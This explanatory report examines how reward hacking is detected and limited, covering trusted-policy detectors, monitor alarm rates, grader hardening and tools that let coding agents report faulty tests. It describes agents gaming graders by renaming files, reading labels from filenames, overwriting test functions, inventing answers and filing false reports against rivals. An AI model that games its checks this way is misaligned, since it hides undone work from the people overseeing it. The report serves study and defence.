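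A team with a good reference policy and no way to collect feedback could use the occupancy penalty or the worst-case method. If people can judge complete runs reliably, reward repair has the advantage of correcting the reward itself.

### What staying close costs

A system that stays near known behaviour gives up discoveries as well as exploits. AlphaGo's Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. If the reference policy imitated human players, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent would play the move at most once in 100 such positions. A policy that always played it there would have a √χ² of about 100 for that decision. With the correlation between proxy and true reward set at 0.9, the move would need a proxy gain of more than 43 standard deviations to outweigh the penalty, even though in Go the proxy is exactly right.

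The same would apply to Falco's head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Pilots' training rules forbid such close passes, so a policy that imitated human pilots would almost never make them. A penalty for departing from that policy would have prevented the attacks, whether they were an artefact of the simulator or a good way to win a real fight.

The quality of the reference policy also matters, since a guarantee of doing at least as well as a poor policy is weak. In the epidemic task, the reference imitated real governments' policies and scored far below a policy trained on the true reward, which may be why staying near it achieved so little. Reward repair depends less on a good reference. It matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference was a randomly initialised policy, although its theorem then guarantees only that it will do no worse than that policy.

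Reward repair can also let a policy move further from the reference, because people examine each new policy's behaviour before the next round of training. But they then have to judge behaviour they have never seen, and could approve a policy that only looks good, as the evaluator did with the robot hand.

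## Testing before and after deployment

Behaviour that only looks good can pass an ordinary performance test as easily as it can fool a person, because such a test usually measures the same quantity that training maximised, in situations typical of the system's work. On a test of average speed, the cars that stopped on the slip road would have scored better than those that merged. A test for reward hacking has to measure something that training did not use. Testers also have to search for bad states, because a sample of typical states will probably miss the rare ones that an optimiser visits on every run.

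### Outcomes kept out of training

The simplest separate measure is a result that the designers wanted but left out of the reward. Counting the cars that reached their destinations would have exposed the stranded ones. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health algorithm this way, by comparing patients' illnesses instead of their costs. OpenAI's trial of its flattering chatbot offered much less protection, because users' ratings counted in both the training and the trial.

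Researchers sometimes have to build a separate measure themselves. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) studied coding agents on nine programming problems whose official tests were faulty, so passing those tests did not show that a program worked. One language model wrote a new checker for each problem from the problem statement alone, and a second, unrelated model derived its own rules. The two sets of rules did not genuinely conflict in any of 424 disputed runs, although both models could have misread a problem statement in the same way.

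A held-out measure loses its value once it influences the system. Pan and colleagues warn that training a policy to avoid setting off a detector optimises the policy against that detector, so it may learn behaviour the detector misses. As with any proxy, picking the best of many finished versions by a held-out score partly selects for errors that happened to raise the score, so the team needs a fresh measurement of the version it chose.

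### Searching for failures that score well

In the 20-switch example, the optimiser found the dangerous state far faster than random testing could. Testers can gain the same advantage by running their own optimiser against the reward and looking closely at whatever scores highest.

*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) tests agents that play economic games against an opponent program that keeps changing its strategy to increase its own profit, using only the results of the games. Such opponents systematically exploited agents that were otherwise strong. According to the paper, a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate how exploitable an agent is. When the researchers added rules based on successful attacks to the agent's instructions, many of those attacks failed.

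Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, searched for faults in the automatic graders that score coding agents. They gave three language models 1,860 tasks and told them to pass each grader without doing the work. The models could not see the graders' code, but they found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22 per cent. One task was to write a script that copies a disk image. An agent's script just gave the original file a second name, and the grader accepted this because it checked only that the file existed and had the right contents. Another task was to write a script that diagnoses disks from their health data. The agent's script used filenames such as "healthy_ssd" instead.

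In an *evaluator stress test*, testers change something that should not affect a solution that works as intended, then check whether the score changes. If they renamed the disk files, a script that did the task properly would give the same diagnoses, but the agent's script would fail. Similarly, a real oscillator would have kept working if testers had moved it away from nearby computers, but the evolved radio receiver would have stopped producing a signal. This method works only if testers think of the right change.

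### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A reference policy can help developers detect reward hacking as well as limit it. Pan and colleagues, who call it a *trusted policy*, used one to build a test for detectors. They trained 74 policies of different sizes on the traffic and epidemic tasks, and one of the researchers used each policy's true reward to label it acceptable or problematic. They left out ambiguous cases. The detectors had to separate the two groups without seeing the true reward.

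Each detector follows the unknown policy through a simulation. At regular intervals, it calculates the distance between the policy's action probabilities and those of the trusted policy in the same state. It then takes the average or range of these distances. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

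| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Jensen–Shannon, average | Hellinger, average | Hellinger, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

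Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. In the task in the third row, where large networks stranded cars, the two averages did little better than guessing. The percentages also come from very few policies. In the bottleneck task, 88.9 per cent means 24 correct comparisons out of 27.

These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is. A policy that had found a much better way to merge would also differ greatly. The best detector for each task did fairly well, but a developer would need labelled policies to identify it.

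### How many alarms are real

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six detectors, which look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward, impossible scores and unusual sequences of actions. Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes from games, simulated robots and other tasks. Of the episodes the detectors flagged, 78.4 per cent were hacks, and the detectors caught 81.7 per cent of all hacks. Two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so they work only where developers can measure both.

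The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how common the fault is, so a share measured in an experiment may not hold after deployment. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs, of which one in 10,000 is faulty. It catches 95 per cent of the faulty runs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the sound ones. It would then flag 95 faulty runs and about 10,000 sound ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

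- Of the 100 faulty runs, 95 cause an alarm.
- Of the 999,900 sound runs, 9,999 cause an alarm.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If the same monitor were used on a system in which one run in 100 was faulty, 49 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Passing every alarm to a second monitor with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so 47 per cent would be real. But this assumes the monitors make mistakes independently, and two monitors that read the same written reasoning would probably be misled by many of the same things.

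### Predicting hacking before training

Monitoring finds a hack after it has happened, but developers can use SimHack to compare training plans before they run them. Deng and colleagues used this statistical model to predict when hacking would take over. For each training problem, SimHack stores the probabilities that a language model's attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. At each simulated step, it draws attempts at random from these probabilities and adjusts them according to the reward each kind of attempt earned. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely, and SimHack estimates the strength of these effects from a few real training runs.

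How often a model hacks before training is, on its own, a poor predictor of when hacking will take over, since it sometimes took over later in models that hacked more at the start. Across eight new training plans, the order of onset that SimHack predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Five real runs of each plan gave a correlation of only 0.67, because runs of the same plan varied widely.

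The researchers then used SimHack to choose four ways of ordering the training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orderings, and before that point the models wrote slightly more correct programs. Developers can therefore train for longer before they have to stop, but the loopholes are still there. The tests covered only two small models and two loopholes. One loophole let the model write the function that tested its own program, and the other let it store the answers to visible examples.

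### Hardening automatic graders

Zeng and colleagues tried to close loopholes automatically. They first moved each grader to a separate environment and copied only the agent's expected output into it, so that the agent could not alter the grader directly. One language model then looked for a way to get full marks without doing the task, and another changed the grader or the list of copied files to block the exploit. The search then restarted on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

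A repair can also block honest solutions. The method therefore accepts a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known good solutions still pass, and a new agent can still solve the task. In one task, all 11 stored solutions still passed after a repair, but the repair excluded a file that a new solution needed. The new agent's failure revealed this, and the next version of the repair included the file.

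The models that did the hardening were weaker than those that tested the result. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark for coding agents.

| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separated grader | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
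| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits but almost none against an agent that could read the code. Searching for new attacks after each repair also helped. In a task based on the Astropy software package, an agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. After the first repair, the attacking model disabled a function that the tests used to compare answers. Later it overwrote the replacement function, made up answers and ended the tests early. All three of Opus 5's attacks with access to the code succeeded when the researchers had collected attacks only on the first version and repaired it once, but none succeeded after the repeated repairs.

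The checks on repairs were needed as well. Without them, the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2 per cent.

An attacker that can read the grader's code still succeeds in most attempts, and this is a realistic threat. Most of the agents whose motives investigators labelled in the Hugging Face incident sought information about the scoring program or access to it. Training also gives an agent far more attempts than the three per task in this evaluation. An exploit that works once in 200 attempts has a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three attempts and a 99.3 per cent chance in 1,000. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model with the repaired graders.

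### Letting agents report a faulty test

An agent that finds a fault in a test can exploit it or report it. Gomez gave coding agents a tool for reporting faults, a written policy against reward hacking, both or neither. Under each condition, eight language models each made five attempts at each of the nine problems with faulty tests. A run counted as hacking if the agent changed the test files or stored answers instead of computing them.

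| What the agents received | Runs with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the share of problems solved did not change significantly. The remaining hacks all came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more than usual with only the tool or only the policy.

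The reports also helped to find faults. Of 154 reports, 153 named the real fault in the test. In the runs where agents had the tool, a monitor that read their visible reasoning and code comments identified the fault 38.2 per cent of the time, which rose to 48.3 per cent when it also read the reports. Gomez suggests that in the Hugging Face incident, such a report could have corrected the agents' false belief that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag.

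This is good evidence about one kind of problem. All nine problems came from a single benchmark, and the hacking rate without help ranged from 2.5 to 77.5 per cent across problems. The full experiment did not include models that rarely hacked. The agents were also told that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the tool and how much from the advice. When several agents compete, they can also exploit a reporting tool. Gomez cites an experiment in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors.

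### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main US rules for autonomous weapons. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use in the field, with exceptions that include semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming attacks.

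A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Retraining a weapon with a new reward might require such a review, but the directive's policy section does not mention rewards or training objectives. A weapon that passed its tests could therefore meet that section's requirements without anyone examining what it had learned to maximise.

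The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets or plans would probably fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

The rules may already be changing. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. The update was due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes it as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has since issued it. The Arms Control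 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has also approved rules on the subject.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

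The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI and requires assurance throughout a system's life.

Some civil rules are more specific. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve planned software changes to medical devices in advance if the manufacturer sets out how it will test them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes the clearest request for evidence about the objective itself. Its 2024 guidance asks developers to explain how the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, relates to the system's performance measures. But the guidance is not binding, and the agency wrote it mainly for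 supervised learning.

### Why a good result may not last

Even a good search reaches only some of the states that an optimiser could reach later. If the search finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the searcher may have been too weak. In the grader experiments, the hardening process could stop when the weaker model found no more exploits, but stronger models still found some. This is another reason to follow RAND's advice to begin with narrow systems, which have fewer states to search.

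Updates can also weaken the evidence from earlier tests, as they did with the X-62A. Suppose an aircraft completes 30 test flights without a failure, but its developers change the software after the 10th and 20th flights. At 95 per cent confidence, the last ten flights rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent for the final version, whereas 30 flights with unchanged software would have ruled out rates above about 10 per cent.

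War makes frequent changes more likely. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar lesson from Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. The enemy also changes tactics, sometimes to create situations that the system handles badly. A team can play the enemy in an exercise, but it can use only the tactics it can think of.

Combat is a poor place to run the missing tests because a failure can kill people, and commanders cannot repeat a battle with the old policy to see whether the new one did better. The separate measure of the outcome may also arrive late or not at all, as with the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike.
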